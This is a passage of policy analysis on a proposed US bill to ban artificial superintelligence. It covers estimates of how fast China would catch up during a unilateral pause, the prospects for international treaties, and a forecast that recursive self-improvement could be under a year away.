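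Opponents of a national pause argue that rivals would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. If these estimates are right, the Sanders and Casar bill could do little to prevent superintelligence unless other countries followed.

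*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The domestic pause would start without these agreements in place. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

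Scher and colleagues see no political will for their full treaty yet and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Arms-control agreements have often developed gradually like this, but that may be too slow for AI. Mowshowitz argues that naively extrapolating from METR's November findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.
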